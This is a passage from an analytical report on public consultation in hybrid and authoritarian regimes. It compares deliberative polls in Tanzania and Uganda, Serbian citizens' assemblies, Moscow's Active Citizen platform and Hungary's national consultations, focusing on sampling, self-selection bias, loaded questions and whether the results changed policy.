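| Paying revenue out to households in cash | −0.29 | −0.01 |
| Spending on health and education instead of infrastructure | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Transparency and oversight | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.33 | +0.13 |

In the first column, the change on saving is indistinguishable from zero and the change on transparency is borderline. The other four are too large for chance to explain easily. *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?*, a summary from the International Growth Centre, a research body that helped pay for the poll, gives some of the results as percentages. Asked whether to sell the gas for revenue or use it for cheap electricity, 62% of the control group chose revenue, compared with 65% of those who only watched the video and 76% of those who deliberated. IMF economists would approve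 of that shift, but not of spending the revenue sooner rather than later, which about 72% of Tanzanians wanted. Two days of discussion did not change that preference.

Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation changed people's minds and information alone did not, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of talking from the effect of learning more. Participants who deliberated in Dar es Salaam also spent two days questioning experts, and their knowledge rose more than twice as much as that of people who saw only a short video. The experiment does show that the video alone was not enough to change people's minds.

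The facilitators in Tanzania do not seem to have steered the result. The organisers assigned them to groups at random and told them to keep their opinions to themselves, and participants' views did not move towards those of their facilitator. In an earlier experiment on oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe, by contrast, facilitators had largely determined what their groups concluded. The Tanzanian groups also did not move towards the initial views of men, richer people or the better educated, although these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate influence.

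### What reached Tanzania's decision-makers

In September 2015 the researchers tested whether the public's answers would influence people closer to power. They surveyed 124 people from the mailing lists of government offices, universities, development banks and charities in Dar es Salaam, and showed a randomly chosen group the poll results before they answered. Three of eight answers changed clearly. People who saw the results moved closer to the public's views by becoming less keen on saving the revenue and keener on public services, but they moved further from the public on foreign borrowing. Support for international oversight of the gas revenue, which ordinary Tanzanians favoured and this elite on balance opposed, did not clearly increase. A larger sample might have revealed smaller effects, but changed survey answers would still not commit respondents to act on them.

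The public supported independent oversight and the publication of gas contracts, both of which the government was resisting at the time. Sandefur and his co-authors say they cannot tell whether the poll led to any change in policy. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the government did not plan to develop the gas commercially until 2020 or later, so in 2015 it had no gas revenue to spend as the public wished. The government could have published the contracts without waiting for revenue, so publication would be a fairer test of whether it acted on the public's views, but neither evaluation covers its later decisions on this.

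### Uganda's first deliberative polls

A year earlier, a team from Makerere University ran deliberative polls in Bududa and Butaleja, two farming districts near Mount Elgon in eastern Uganda. Floods and rock slides regularly force people there to leave their homes. The American aid agency USAID paid for the polls and Stanford advised on them. Fishkin, Roy William Mayega and colleagues report the results in *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus* (Fishkin and Mansbridge, 2017).

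Participants rated 36 policy options on resettlement, land management and population pressure. Interviewers chose households at random, then one person in each. About nine in ten of the people they approached completed the two-day deliberation, 201 in Bududa and 217 in Butaleja. Most participants had only primary schooling or none, so the organisers used videos instead of written briefings and collected answers in spoken interviews.

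In each district, ratings of eleven options changed by more than chance would easily explain. Some changes show people working through practical details. In Butaleja, the share who thought a text-message warning system important fell from 60% to 42%, while support for sirens rose from 79% to 92%. The researchers think participants had realised how unreliable the electricity and the phone network were. Support for making communities clear silt from riverbeds fell from 55% to 42% in Butaleja, where people discussed the machinery it would require, but rose from 52% to 64% in Bududa. If the organisers had been pushing participants towards approved answers, support would probably have moved in the same direction in both districts.

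Officials can learn less from the highest-rated options. After deliberation, 99% of participants in both districts thought it important to encourage girls as well as boys to go to school, but at least 96% had already thought so. Participants could also rate every option as important, because they didn't have to choose between options within a fixed budget.

The answers on schools and clinics did conflict with what officials were doing. The districts had been merging small health centres and schools into larger and better ones, which meant longer journeys. Participants in Bududa gave top ratings to small village clinics and to one-classroom schools in remote areas, an idea that officials had not been considering. They explained that some parents kept daughters at home because they feared assault on the long walk to school. Mayega and colleagues found district officials "receptive" to these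 arguments, but they document no clinic or school that the districts reopened or built as a result, and leave the effect on policy to a separate analysis.

### Two citizens' assemblies in Serbia

The Institute for Philosophy and Social Theory at the University of Belgrade organised Serbia's first citizens' assemblies in November 2020, holding them online because of the pandemic. In Belgrade, 31 people discussed expanding the pedestrian zone in the city centre, and in Valjevo, a smaller city in the west, 33 people discussed air pollution. In a single day, participants talked in small groups, questioned experts, put proposals to politicians and voted on them.

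In *Promises and Challenges of Deliberative and Participatory Innovations in Hybrid Regimes*, Fiket and Đorđević (2022) explain why their team did not rely on random selection. Some critics of citizens' assemblies argue that a random draw leaves out the people who are already fighting over an issue and turns a political conflict into a technical problem. The team therefore gave two seats in each group of about eight to activists. It filled the other seats by quota, reserving places for residents with disabilities, parents of small children and, in Valjevo, employees of the factory that pollutes the city most. In Belgrade, recruiters found people through chains of acquaintances.

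This made the discussion livelier but the group less representative, so its votes cannot be taken as the opinion of the city. Before the event, the Belgrade participants rated their interest in politics at 3.2 out of 4 on average, whereas in a 2018 national survey only about a fifth of Serbs were quite or very interested.

All the invited experts came, but most of the politicians did not. In Belgrade, the director of city planning and the president of the central municipality attended, but the deputy mayor and the transport officials, who were largely responsible for the decision, did not. The governing majority's representatives at the Belgrade session did not try to answer the participants' questions. In Valjevo, the organisers invited seven decision-makers, but nobody from the governing majority came, only an opposition councillor and a safety officer from the polluting factory.

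Fiket, Ilić and Pudar Draško (2022), in *Failed Expectations*, surveyed the Belgrade participants before and after the deliberation. They did not ask directly about trust in institutions. The nearest measure, satisfaction with local democracy, fell from 3.97 to 3.07 out of 10. Participants' interest in politics, confidence in taking part and belief in their own influence did not change detectably.

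The fall in satisfaction is weak evidence by itself, because there were only 30 participants and no control group. Chance alone would produce a change that clear on any one question about one time in forty, but the survey had seven such questions, so the chance of seeing at least one such change was about one in six. Other answers make the finding more believable. Participants found the politicians' comments the least helpful part of the day. Everyone said they would join a local initiative in future, but nobody chose the option of doing so if the local government started it. In a deliberative poll in Turin in 2007, by contrast, satisfaction with democracy rose, mostly after the session with politicians. Meeting officials can apparently raise or lower people's opinion of them, depending on whether the officials answer their questions.

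Neither assembly led to a decision by the authorities, and the effects Fiket and Đorđević identify were outside government. A Belgrade civic group, the Ministry of Space, took up the idea and held three public forums a year later. The organisers' network also turned the experience into a handbook, People Powered's *How to run a deliberative mini-public in a hybrid regime*, for use in Serbia and four neighbouring countries.

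### What independence improved

Independence from government widened the agenda. The Tanzanian questionnaire asked about outside oversight and secret contracts, which a government resisting both would have been unlikely to choose as subjects. The Serbian team took its topics from movements that had already campaigned on them. The gain was smaller in Uganda. Researchers there began with focus groups in the two districts, but the advisory group that drew up the options included local and national officials and kept to measures that the districts might feasibly carry out. The conveners were also not entirely free of the state, since CGD's fieldwork needed a permit from Tanzania's Commission for Science and Technology, which a less tolerant government could have refused.

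The quality of the sample depended more on money and method. Tanzania's was excellent because foundations and aid agencies paid for a national random sample and for bringing hundreds of people to Dar es Salaam. In Uganda, men made up 59% of participants in Bududa and 66% in Butaleja, because interviewers had to choose from the household members listed by the first person they met. The Serbian organisers were just as independent, but they had a small budget and chose not to select participants at random.

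Some evidence suggests that people spoke freely. Tanzanians who trusted the government less wanted more transparency, as one would expect if both answers were sincere. Half of the Belgrade participants rated their satisfaction with local democracy at 0 or 1 out of 10 before the assembly began. But Fiket and Đorđević believe that people in Belgrade feel freer to criticise than people in smaller towns, and the published survey covers only Belgrade. In Uganda, community leaders and local authorities backed the polls, and participants gave their answers aloud to an interviewer. This could greatly affect answers about the conduct of those authorities, though it matters little for a question about sirens.

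The Tanzanian result is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check. The researchers registered their main measures before the event, and the supplement to the journal version, *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022), gives the location of the data. These safeguards are useful because Fishkin invented the method and co-wrote the evaluations of both African projects. Birdsall and colleagues also record that the study group guiding the Tanzanian poll included a ruling-party politician and two opposition leaders, so the government's rivals had first-hand knowledge of the exercise. In Serbia, most journalists ignored the assemblies, which made it easy for politicians to ignore them too.

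### The price in uptake

Fiket and Đorđević see a dilemma for organisers in hybrid regimes. If the state supports an assembly, its recommendations may become policy, but the state will probably use it to make its rule look legitimate. If academics or activists run it, the public has more reason to trust it, but the government can safely ignore it. They add that Serbia's ruling party regards an election victory as permission to carry out any policy, which leaves little room for advice from citizens between elections.

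The three cases fit the second half of this argument, since none has a documented change in policy, but they do not prove that independence was the cause. Tanzania's revenue was still years away, and the Ugandan evaluation did not follow the districts' later decisions. The Ugandan case also shows that independence can be partial. Officials who had helped to prepare the poll at least listened to its results, while those in Valjevo did not come.

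No one with power in any of the three countries promised beforehand to act on the result. An outside convener can ask for such a promise. Zeguo's Party secretary made one to the academics' sample, but it covered only projects his own officials had proposed. A company such as Meta is in a similar position when it runs a deliberation about its own products, because it can carry out the result but also chooses the questions. A Tanzanian minister might have agreed to let a random sample choose between clinics and roads, but probably not to let it decide whether foreigners should inspect the gas accounts.

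## Moscow's Active Citizen voting platform

Moscow's city government can carry out whatever residents choose, which the researchers in Tanzania, Uganda and Serbia could not do. It also consults far more people. Active Citizen, its website and mobile app for voting on city questions, opened on 21 May 2014. Московская правда's friendly anniversary article, *Десять лет «Активного гражданина»* (2026), reports that 56,830 people took part in the first vote, on whether Moscow should move to winter time.

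At first, anyone with a Russian mobile phone number could register. The city has since tightened access for at least some votes. A September 2026 vote on its summer festival required a standard or full account on the city's main website, according to *Москвичи выберут лучшие форматы мероприятий проекта «Лето в Москве»* from the city news agency, Агентство «Москва». Voters earn points that they can exchange for metro rides, museum tickets and similar rewards.

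By that month more than 7 million people had joined and the city had held over 7,900 votes. The city also counts 357 million "opinions", according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Сергунина*, which are individual answers to questions. In April 2023 the city's own project page, ICT.Moscow's *Active Citizen*, put average participation in a city-wide poll at 200,000 people, only about 3% of the 6 million who had joined by then.

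A random sample of 200,000 people would be extremely accurate, but ordinary votes on Active Citizen are open to any eligible user, so the participants are volunteers, and some come for the points. The platform can also be used with a proper sample. Московская правда's *«Активный гражданин» стал площадкой для первого онлайн‑опроса Росстата в Москве* (2026) describes a labour survey that the state statistics agency ran on it in July 2026, admitting only users who belonged to the agency's own sample.

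### What the city asks

*Digitalising City Governance in Russia* (Gritsenko and Indukaev, 2021) collected the city's published results for 763 city-wide polls between May 2014 and August 2019, in which residents cast 75.6 million votes. It sorted the polls by what residents were deciding.

| Subject of the poll | Votes (millions) | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events and temporary services | 23.8 | 31% | The programme of a city festival |
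| Permanent services | 16.4 | 22% | The opening hours of a health centre |
| Buildings and equipment | 14.8 | 20% | The location of a public service office |
| Names and symbols | 8.3 | 11% | The colour of a metro line on the map |
| Rankings | 7.1 | 9% | The best doctor or teacher |
| Rules | 5.1 | 7% | The hours for noisy work in apartments |

The shares are approximate, because a computer program that was 64% accurate did the first sorting, which the researchers then corrected by hand. The city's results pages also left out some disputed votes, including the one on housing renovation. Even so, the pattern is fairly clear, and Gritsenko and Indukaev judge most of the polls inconsequential. The construction department, with a budget of 525 billion roubles, drew fewer votes than the committee for public services, which had 350 million. In the same period, 11% of residents' letters to the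 city's legislature concerned citizens' rights and public order, subjects that never appeared on the platform.

The city chooses every question and writes the possible answers. Residents could not propose a poll, and all the polls that Gritsenko and Indukaev studied were multiple choice. Almost all included an option to leave the decision to experts, but none let voters answer "I have no opinion". Some recent votes also invite written suggestions, but only on the subject the city has chosen.

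The points make this control more valuable. The newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* examined individual voting records in 2018 and found that many users had rated improvements to far more parks across Moscow than they were likely to have visited. People who vote without an opinion are easily swayed by the wording or order of the answers. Other polls were closer to advertising. One asked drivers whether they knew about a new online service for paying fines, under a title saying that the service helped them.

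Moscow also asks residents about AI, apparently in separate surveys. CNews' *Москвичи назвали главные требования к ИИ будущего* (2026) reports that in the latest survey an average of 73% rated safety, confidentiality and resistance to cyberattack 9 or 10 out of 10, and that an official said the city was using such answers to set priorities for its services. Hardly anyone wants an unsafe AI system, so almost any policy would fit this answer. Officials would learn more from asking whether the police may use AI to identify protesters, but they might welcome that question much less.

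### Why the city built it

Sergei Sobyanin became mayor of Moscow in 2010. In the winter of 2011–2012, large crowds in the city protested against electoral fraud, and some protesters also demanded a say in local government. Anastasia Rakova, the deputy mayor behind Active Citizen, credited the platform with preventing conflicts and making the mayor's decisions more legitimate.

Schlaufer (2021), in *Why do nondemocratic regimes promote e-participation?*, used interviews and official documents to identify the city's motives, which she grouped into three ways of winning acceptance: taking in residents' preferences, making residents more satisfied with what the city delivers, and spreading an image of a modern and responsive government. One interviewee expected that if most people had agreed to something on the platform, "they will, afterwards, not complain about it". An organiser in Wenling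 gave much the same reason for holding budget meetings.

All three concern sociological legitimacy. The city can pursue them sincerely, and it needs accurate answers for the first two. But Schlaufer concludes that the city can combine them without giving up any of its power to decide.

### The 2017 vote on demolishing apartment blocks

In 2017 Sobyanin launched a programme to demolish thousands of homes, mostly in five-storey blocks from the Khrushchev era, and give the owners apartments in new buildings. Some blocks were dilapidated, but others were sound. Many analysts thought construction companies close to the city government had pushed for such a large programme.

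Under federal law, a general meeting of a building's owners had to decide whether to join. At least half of those entitled to vote had to attend, and they could debate before voting. In May 2017 the city issued a regulation that let an Active Citizen vote replace the meeting. Owners could vote yes or no from their phones without hearing from their neighbours. Those who couldn't use the platform could vote at city service offices, where staff allegedly encouraged them to vote yes.

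The city also planned to count everyone who did not vote as a supporter. In a building of 100 apartments where 30 owners voted for demolition, 20 voted against and 50 did not vote, this rule would put support at 80%. In June, after criticism, Sobyanin announced that non-voters would instead be divided in proportion to the votes cast, which would lower support in the same building to 60%.

Estecahandy (2023) reports in *The Democratic Illusion through the Technological Illusion* that about 90% of voters said yes, and that officials quickly cited this as overwhelming support. He suggests that the platform led people to accept a policy they would otherwise have opposed. That goes further than the evidence, because a majority of people living in crumbling buildings may well have wanted a new apartment. But one owner told Gritsenko and Indukaev that his neighbours had formed a majority against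 demolition only because they talked face to face. This is a single interview, but it shows that owners could lose the chance to form such a majority when a vote replaced the meeting. Owners also had far more at stake than people choosing a festival programme, because they could lose their homes if their neighbours voted yes.

### Choosing where to honour Luhansk, but not whether

In July 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the city asked residents where in Moscow to place the name of the "Luhansk People's Republic". Russia had recognised this separatist territory in eastern Ukraine as a state just before the invasion. Nearly 110,000 people voted between 1 and 4 July. Estecahandy gives the result:

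- 56.85% chose a site described as close to the British embassy.
- 13.78% chose one between the Lithuanian and Belgian embassies.
- 10.64% chose one close to the German consulate.
- 18.73% left the decision to specialists.

Nobody could vote against the name. A resident who opposed the war could pick a site, leave the choice to specialists or not vote, and either of the first two would help to confirm the name. The percentages did not count people who stayed away, so the published result could have looked the same even if every opponent in the city had done so. Some of the 18.73% may have meant their answer as a protest, and others may have had no preference among the sites, but the result does not show how many belonged to each group.

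The vote therefore shows where fewer than 1% of the city's residents preferred to put the name, but cannot show whether Muscovites wanted the name. Because the descriptions of the sites mentioned embassies, choosing a site was also a political gesture towards countries that supported Ukraine.

The city had used a similar design before. In the summer of 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, it asked which tree should represent Moscow on an avenue in Sevastopol, the peninsula's largest city. The poll drew 367,511 votes, the most of any that year, and its question again presupposed the political decision.

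In 2015, the city asked residents whether to rename the metro station Voikovskaya, and gave them the option to say no. The station honours a revolutionary who took part in the execution of the tsar's family. Residents voted to keep the name, although both opposition activists and the Russian Orthodox Church wanted it changed. Opposition politicians accused the city of manipulating the result. Gritsenko and Indukaev found no conclusive evidence either way, and no sign that the city had favoured the old name, but the dispute badly damaged trust in the platform.

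### What the blockchain protects

In late 2017 Moscow began recording votes on a blockchain, a digital record that many computers can copy. Each new entry is mathematically tied to the earlier ones, so anyone with a copy can detect a later change. In the best-known blockchains, such as Bitcoin's, no single participant controls what goes into the record. The city said its own blockchain would make it hard to accuse officials of altering results.

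According to Estecahandy, a computer controlled by the city writes every vote into Active Citizen's record, and the other computers can only read and check it. Observers can therefore detect whether a vote was altered later, but not whether the votes the city entered came from real residents who each voted once. The city also runs the accounts and the software that looks for dishonest accounts, so outsiders have to trust it on both.

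These checks still let users confirm that the city counted their own votes correctly. Since 2015 the city has also published when and where people voted, and activists and journalists have used these figures to look for irregularities. But publishing more about individual votes can make voters less safe. The blockchain stores a secret identifier instead of a name, but the city holds the account details, so voters have to trust officials not to match the two.

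Even if the city had solved all of these problems and every entry had come from a verified resident, the Luhansk vote would still have had no option to reject the name. The renovation programme would still have replaced a meeting with a yes-or-no vote, and an accurate record of the votes would not have settled how to count people who didn't vote. A secure count ensures that the published total matches the choices people made, but the city had already decided the question, the answers, who could vote and the counting rule, and it alone decided what to do with the result.

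### Potholes and votes for the mayor

Active Citizen has a sister platform, Nash Gorod ("Our City"), where residents report problems such as broken roads. Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption organisation had already built a pothole-reporting site, Rosyama, which received 56,919 reports between May 2011 and May 2014 and recorded 15,966 repairs. The organisation wanted the site to hold officials to account and draw people into a wider campaign against corruption. Rakova later said the city's platform had succeeded as an alternative to such opposition projects.

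Gorgulu, Sharafutdinova and Steinbuks (2020), in *Political Dividends of Digital Participatory Governance*, tested whether complaints affected support for Sobyanin. They combined more than 200,000 pothole complaints, nearly all from Nash Gorod, with results from 125 districts in the 2013 and 2018 mayoral elections. People who already like the mayor may be more willing to use his website, which could skew a simple comparison. Repeated freezing and thawing breaks wet asphalt, so to avoid this bias they estimated how many votes followed from the extra complaints in districts that had more days of such weather.

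Each additional complaint before an election was associated with 29 to 44 more votes for Mayor Sobyanin, whereas an earlier study in San Diego found that more pothole complaints reduced incumbents' votes. The results probably differ because Moscow repairs its roads quickly. Officials reported resolving 80% of complaints within about two weeks, and Sobyanin did better where repairs were faster. One complaint could be linked to dozens of votes because thousands of people may drive over the repaired road.

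The weather method does not fully separate the effect of complaints from the effect of repairs. A hard winter also brings out more road crews, and voters may reward the repairs whether or not anyone used the platform. The official figures are also somewhat inflated, because some officials posted doctored photographs of repairs and lost their jobs when residents exposed them.

Drivers and the mayor both benefited, and voters can reasonably reward good roads, but Sobyanin could gain this support without facing a fair contest. Golos, an independent election monitor, agreed that the 2018 vote was free of fraud but questioned the fairness of his electoral strategy. Improving roads also gives a rich city visible results, while hospitals and schools are much harder to improve. The study did not examine Active Citizen's votes, so it does not show that letting residents choose a metro station's name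 wins the mayor any support.

### What residents gained

Arkhipova and Starshinova (2021) conclude in *Crowd Voting via Online Platforms as a Way of Citizens' Public Participation* that the city lets residents decide minor local matters and keeps strategic decisions for itself. Minor matters can still be important to the people they affect. Residents cast 4.9 million votes on permanent health services, and a clinic that opens at a convenient hour is a real improvement. One user enjoyed telling friends that residents had chosen a street's lamps together.

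The best case is a 2014 vote on school holidays. The education department wanted all Moscow schools to follow one calendar and asked parents to choose it. Most schools used long terms, but some had switched to shorter ones with more frequent breaks. The vote split almost evenly between the two, so the department dropped its plan and let each school choose. Nearly half the city's schools then adopted the shorter terms.

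A few years later the department tried to shorten the holidays in that system without holding a vote. More than 100,000 people signed a petition against the change on an independent website, and many argued that officials had no right to overturn what parents had voted for. The department gave way. No law bound the department to the earlier result, but the city had told residents for years that their votes decided things, and parents could now hold it to that claim.

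Some of the platform's critics use it for the same reason. During the pandemic, officials moved a public hearing on a huge construction project in the Zyuzino district onto Active Citizen. The local politician Konstantin Yankauskas campaigned against the move but also urged everyone in the district to vote.

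## Hungary's national consultations

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, used national consultations to ask about the most divisive subjects in national politics, including migration, the European Union (EU) and the war in Ukraine. Moscow, by contrast, asks its residents mostly about minor local matters. For most consultations, the Hungarian government posted a questionnaire to about 8 million adults, with a letter from Orbán introducing the issue. It had held fourteen consultations by March 2025, according to the independent Hungarian news site Telex (*The Orbán government likes to reference what Hungarians want*, 2025). Usually 15–20% of the electorate replied. The record was 2.36 million replies, to a 2017 questionnaire on the "Soros plan", an alleged scheme by the financier George Soros to bring migrants to Europe.

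The replies had no legal force. Svensson, Molnar and Batory found in *(e-)Participation and propaganda* no dedicated law on the consultations and no independent body that could verify the count. Two opposition members of parliament who wanted to inspect the handling of the Soros questionnaires had 90 minutes to visit three sites and travel between them.

Hungarian referendums have stricter rules than national consultations, such as the requirement that more than half of eligible voters cast a valid vote. In October 2016, Orbán held a referendum against an EU plan to distribute asylum seekers among member states. An overwhelming majority of those who voted sided with him, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The government then held two national consultations in 2017, as Batory and Svensson recount in *The use and abuse of participatory governance by populist governments* (2019).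 Consultations had no minimum turnout, so low participation could not invalidate them.

### Loaded questions

The early consultations left people more room to disagree. In 2011 the government sent out twelve questions about a new constitution, each with three or four possible answers. Nearly a million people replied, and some of the proposals did not win a majority. Orbán said the replies had led him to drop one of them, extra votes for parents of young children. This is the clearest case of a consultation changing a policy, but Batory and Svensson suspect that the government included some of the proposals as red herrings.

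By 2017 each question had only two answers, and the government's preferred one always came first. One question began with recent terrorist attacks, then stated that "Brussels wants to force Hungary to let in illegal immigrants". Respondents could choose to detain these people, "to keep Hungarian people safe", or let them move freely around the country.

The item links immigrants to terrorism before the question and presents a disputed claim about the EU as fact. The European Commission publicly called several claims in the questionnaire incorrect or highly misleading. Only the first answer includes a reason. There was no answer for people who wanted open reception centres, or a decision on each asylum claim before anyone was detained. Mikola points out in *Asking the wrong questions, the wrong way* that such wording leaves opponents only a nonsensical reply, because they must agree to something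 the questionnaire has just described as harmful.

Opposition groups write leading questions too. Mikola quotes a questionnaire in which an opposition movement blamed the government's price caps for food shortages and then asked whether the caps had achieved their goal. Momentum, an opposition party, collected the government's consultation forms and offered them to poor families as fuel.

### Five tests of the consultations

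Batory and Svensson assessed the seven consultations from 2010 to 2017 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it tests | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether people can choose freely among a wide range of views | Increasingly biased questions, some with false information |
| Process | Whether the organiser handles replies openly and fairly | No published method or archive, and contradictory figures that outsiders could not verify |
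| Effect | Whether replies change policy | At best, support for policies the government had already chosen |
| Use of resources | Whether the exercise achieves its aims at reasonable cost | Expensive publicly funded campaigns for the government's answer, and no public money for opponents |
| Communication | Whether the organiser presents it as an improvement to democracy | Constant praise of participation, with respondents described as "the people" |

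Both researchers worked at Central European University, which Orbán's government was targeting with legislation and a political campaign. They had reason to dislike the government, but anyone can read the questionnaires and check their assessment of the content.

The political benefit to Orbán is harder to establish. Support for his party, Fidesz, rose from 24% to 32% between March and September 2015, around the time of a consultation on "immigration and terrorism". Large numbers of refugees were also reaching Hungary that year, so the consultation may have had little to do with the rise.

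### Three measurements of one opinion

In March 2025 Orbán announced Voks 2025, a vote on Ukraine's membership of the EU. Its single question was "Do you support Ukraine becoming a member of the European Union?", according to Social Europe's *Hungary's 'National Consultations' Are Not Referendums*. Tisza, the main opposition party, asked almost the same question in its own questionnaire. *Almost 60% of Hungarians support Ukraine's accession to EU* (Balachuk and Krychkovska, 2025) reports that 58.18% of Tisza's more than 1.1 million respondents said yes. In the government's vote, 95% of 2.278 million respondents said no.

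Both questions were short and fairly neutral, so their wording cannot explain the gap. The government campaigned outside the form. According to Telex's *One-third of voters cast their votes in the government's advisory poll* (2025), it advertised on billboards and during televised football matches, and emailed people who had given their addresses to get information about vaccines. Fidesz warned that Ukrainian membership would bring disease, crime and war.

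Several pollsters asked representative samples about Ukraine's EU membership that spring, but their questions differed. The Republikon Institute, a liberal think tank critical of Orbán, offered two ways to say yes in *Opinions on Ukraine's EU membership* (2025). Fifteen per cent chose fast-track membership within three or four years, and 32% chose membership in seven to ten years on the same terms as other countries. Századvég (2025), a research institute close to Orbán's government, reports the share who thought that current circumstances justified accession. People who wanted Ukraine to join later could reasonably have answered no. Hungarian Conservative's *Two-Thirds of Hungarians Reject Ukraine's EU Accession* gives two results from Nézőpont, another pollster close to the government. Eurobarometer (2025), the European Commission's regular survey, asked about granting Ukraine candidate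 status, an earlier step than membership.

| Survey in 2025 | Organiser's position | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza questionnaire, results in April | Opposition party | 58% | 42% |
| Republikon Institute, March–April | Critical of the government | 47% | 46% |
| Eurobarometer, spring | EU institution | 34% | 60% |
| Nézőpont, April | Close to the government | 29% | 62% |
| Nézőpont, May | Close to the government | 23% | 67% |
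| Századvég, March | Close to the government | 25% | 71% |
| Voks 2025, results in June | Government | 5% | 95% |

More Hungarians probably opposed Ukrainian membership than supported it, though Voks 2025 greatly exaggerated the existing majority. The Commission had no reason to exaggerate opposition, and the Republikon Institute notes that Medián, an independent pollster, had also found a majority against. Kyiv Independent's *Most Magyar voters against Hungary aiding Ukraine, split on Kyiv's EU bid* (2026) describes a survey from the weeks after Orbán lost power, in which 54% still opposed reopening Ukraine's accession talks and 27% were in favour.

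The campaign may also have enlarged that majority. In half a year, opposition to Ukraine's accession rose by six points in the Eurobarometer and support fell by five. Telex's *EU poll shows impact of Hungarian government's campaign against Ukraine's EU accession* (2025) attributes this shift to the government's advertising. That is plausible, but the survey cannot separate the effect of the advertising from that of news about the war, because there was no comparable group of Hungarians who had not been exposed to the advertising.

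### Where the supporters of accession went

Self-selection bias arises when people choose whether to take part and participants hold different views from non-participants. The two party-run polls show roughly how large the bias was.

About 114,000 people (5% of 2.278 million) told the government they supported accession, though the published count of votes against implies slightly fewer, 110,000. In the Tisza poll, about 640,000 people (58.18% of 1.1 million) supported it. Even if all 114,000 also told Tisza they supported accession, 526,000 people, or 82% of the supporters who answered either poll, expressed support only in the Tisza poll. If nobody answered both, the share is 85%.

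These figures depend on both counts being accurate, and some people may have changed their minds between April and June. But the gap is too large for small errors to matter much. The Tisza poll had the opposite gap, with about 460,000 opponents of accession, while the government counted 2.17 million.

The representative polls show that opponents of accession were far more likely than supporters to reply to the government. If Nézőpont's May figures, which suited Orbán, were exactly right, 5.2 million of Hungary's roughly 7.8 million voters opposed accession and 1.8 million supported it. About 41% of opponents would then have replied, but only 6% of supporters. With the Republikon Institute's figures, the rates are 60% and 3%.

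More replies would not have solved this. If the government had persuaded twice as many people on each side to reply, it would have received 4.6 million forms, a majority of the electorate, and 95% would still have said no. The result depends on how much more likely one side is to reply than the other, so a bigger campaign changes it only if it narrows that difference.

A large sample reduces only the error due to chance. That error is about three percentage points either way for a random sample of 1,000 people, and would be less than a tenth of a point for one of 2.28 million. Voks 2025 was at least 24 points away from every representative poll in the table. The usual remedy for self-selection is random sampling, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. Ordinary votes on Moscow's Active Citizen platform have the same weakness as Voks 2025, and so would an open vote among a chatbot's users.

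The 2017 Soros consultation shows the same bias within a single exercise. In figures that Svensson and colleagues obtained from the prime minister's office, 0.3% of paper replies supported the first part of the alleged plan, compared with 6.5% of online replies. About 6,800 people supported it on paper and 11,600 online, although paper replies outnumbered online ones by twelve to one. Some of the difference may come from people voting more than once online, which the website did not prevent. In Voks 2025, however, only about a tenth of the votes were cast online, so duplicate online votes cannot account for much of the 95%.

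Opponents had a sensible reason not to take part. The government presented the number of participants as proof of support, so even a dissenting reply helped make the consultation look successful.

### A mandate for a decision already made

Orbán announced the result on 26 June 2025, at a summit of EU leaders. According to DW's *Orban to continue anti-Ukrainian course after 'referendum'* (2025), he said he came "with a strong mandate" and spoke "with the voice of over 2 million Hungarians". The other 26 leaders issued their conclusions on Ukraine without him. But he could go on blocking the accession talks, with or without a poll, because each new stage needs unanimous agreement.

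Orbán's policy also predated the result, since he had vetoed a joint declaration calling for faster accession three months earlier, on 20 March. The government had promised to "stick to what they answer", much as Zeguo's Party secretary promised to fund whatever his sample ranked highest. But Orbán's government could be fairly sure of the answer because it knew from earlier consultations who would reply, whereas Zeguo's leaders did not know what a random sample would choose and were surprised by its answer.

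Defenders of the vote saw it as unusually democratic. In Magyar Nemzet's *Brussels Afraid to Ask Its People* (2025), Erik Tóth of the Center for Fundamental Rights, a pro-government think tank, argues that Hungary's government was the only one in the EU to base its position on a genuine mandate from society. Orbán had long said that politicians who involve people between elections deserve praise. The defenders have a fair point that more than 2 million people answered and that other governments rarely ask. But more than 5 million voters did not answer, so the responses do not amount to a mandate from the country.

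The distinction was easy to miss abroad. The *Social Europe* article describes an interview in which a DW journalist asked the EU's enlargement commissioner about Hungary's "referendum". DW's report in June had called the vote a nonbinding referendum, but also explained that nobody outside the government could verify the result.

### An election the government could lose

By June 2025, opinion polls put Tisza ahead of Fidesz. Orbán told a private audience that these polls were false and that Voks 2025 was the only credible measure of the parties' strength. Fidesz pointed out that twice as many people had taken part in Voks 2025 as in Tisza's poll.

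On 12 April 2026 Tisza won two thirds of the seats in parliament. *Országgyűlési választások Magyarországon* (2026), from the national statistics office KSH, gives a preliminary turnout of 79.6%, compared with 29% for Voks 2025. Three days before the vote, Medián (2026) had used its five latest representative surveys to forecast a two-thirds majority for Tisza. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, noted at the time that pollsters linked to the government still showed Fidesz slightly ahead.

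Some in Fidesz seem to have believed the party's own figures. Mérték (2026), a Hungarian media-research group, describes election-night interviews with less senior Fidesz politicians who had not expected to lose. It blames propaganda and falsified polls, not the consultations in particular. But Voks 2025 could easily have contributed to their misjudgement, since it showed how many people Fidesz could mobilise and very little about everyone else.

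The election was not a fair contest. Civil observers found that the rules strengthened the government's advantages and limited legal remedies, but that the voting was technically sound (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2026). Hungary was therefore a hybrid regime in which the incumbent could lose. This gave Hungarians some protection that Muscovites lacked. An opposition party could put the government's question to the public on its own, independent pollsters could publish contradictory results, and a real vote eventually tested Orbán's claim about his support.

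Losing power also exposed the organisers to investigation. HVG's *Nyomozás indult Orbánék Tisza-adóval riogató nemzeti konzultációjának ügyében* (2026) reports that in July the authorities opened a criminal inquiry into a consultation that had warned of tax rises under Tisza. Prosecutors see grounds to suspect that public money was mismanaged. The inquiry concerns the spending, however, so a future government could still send out loaded questions if it managed the money properly.

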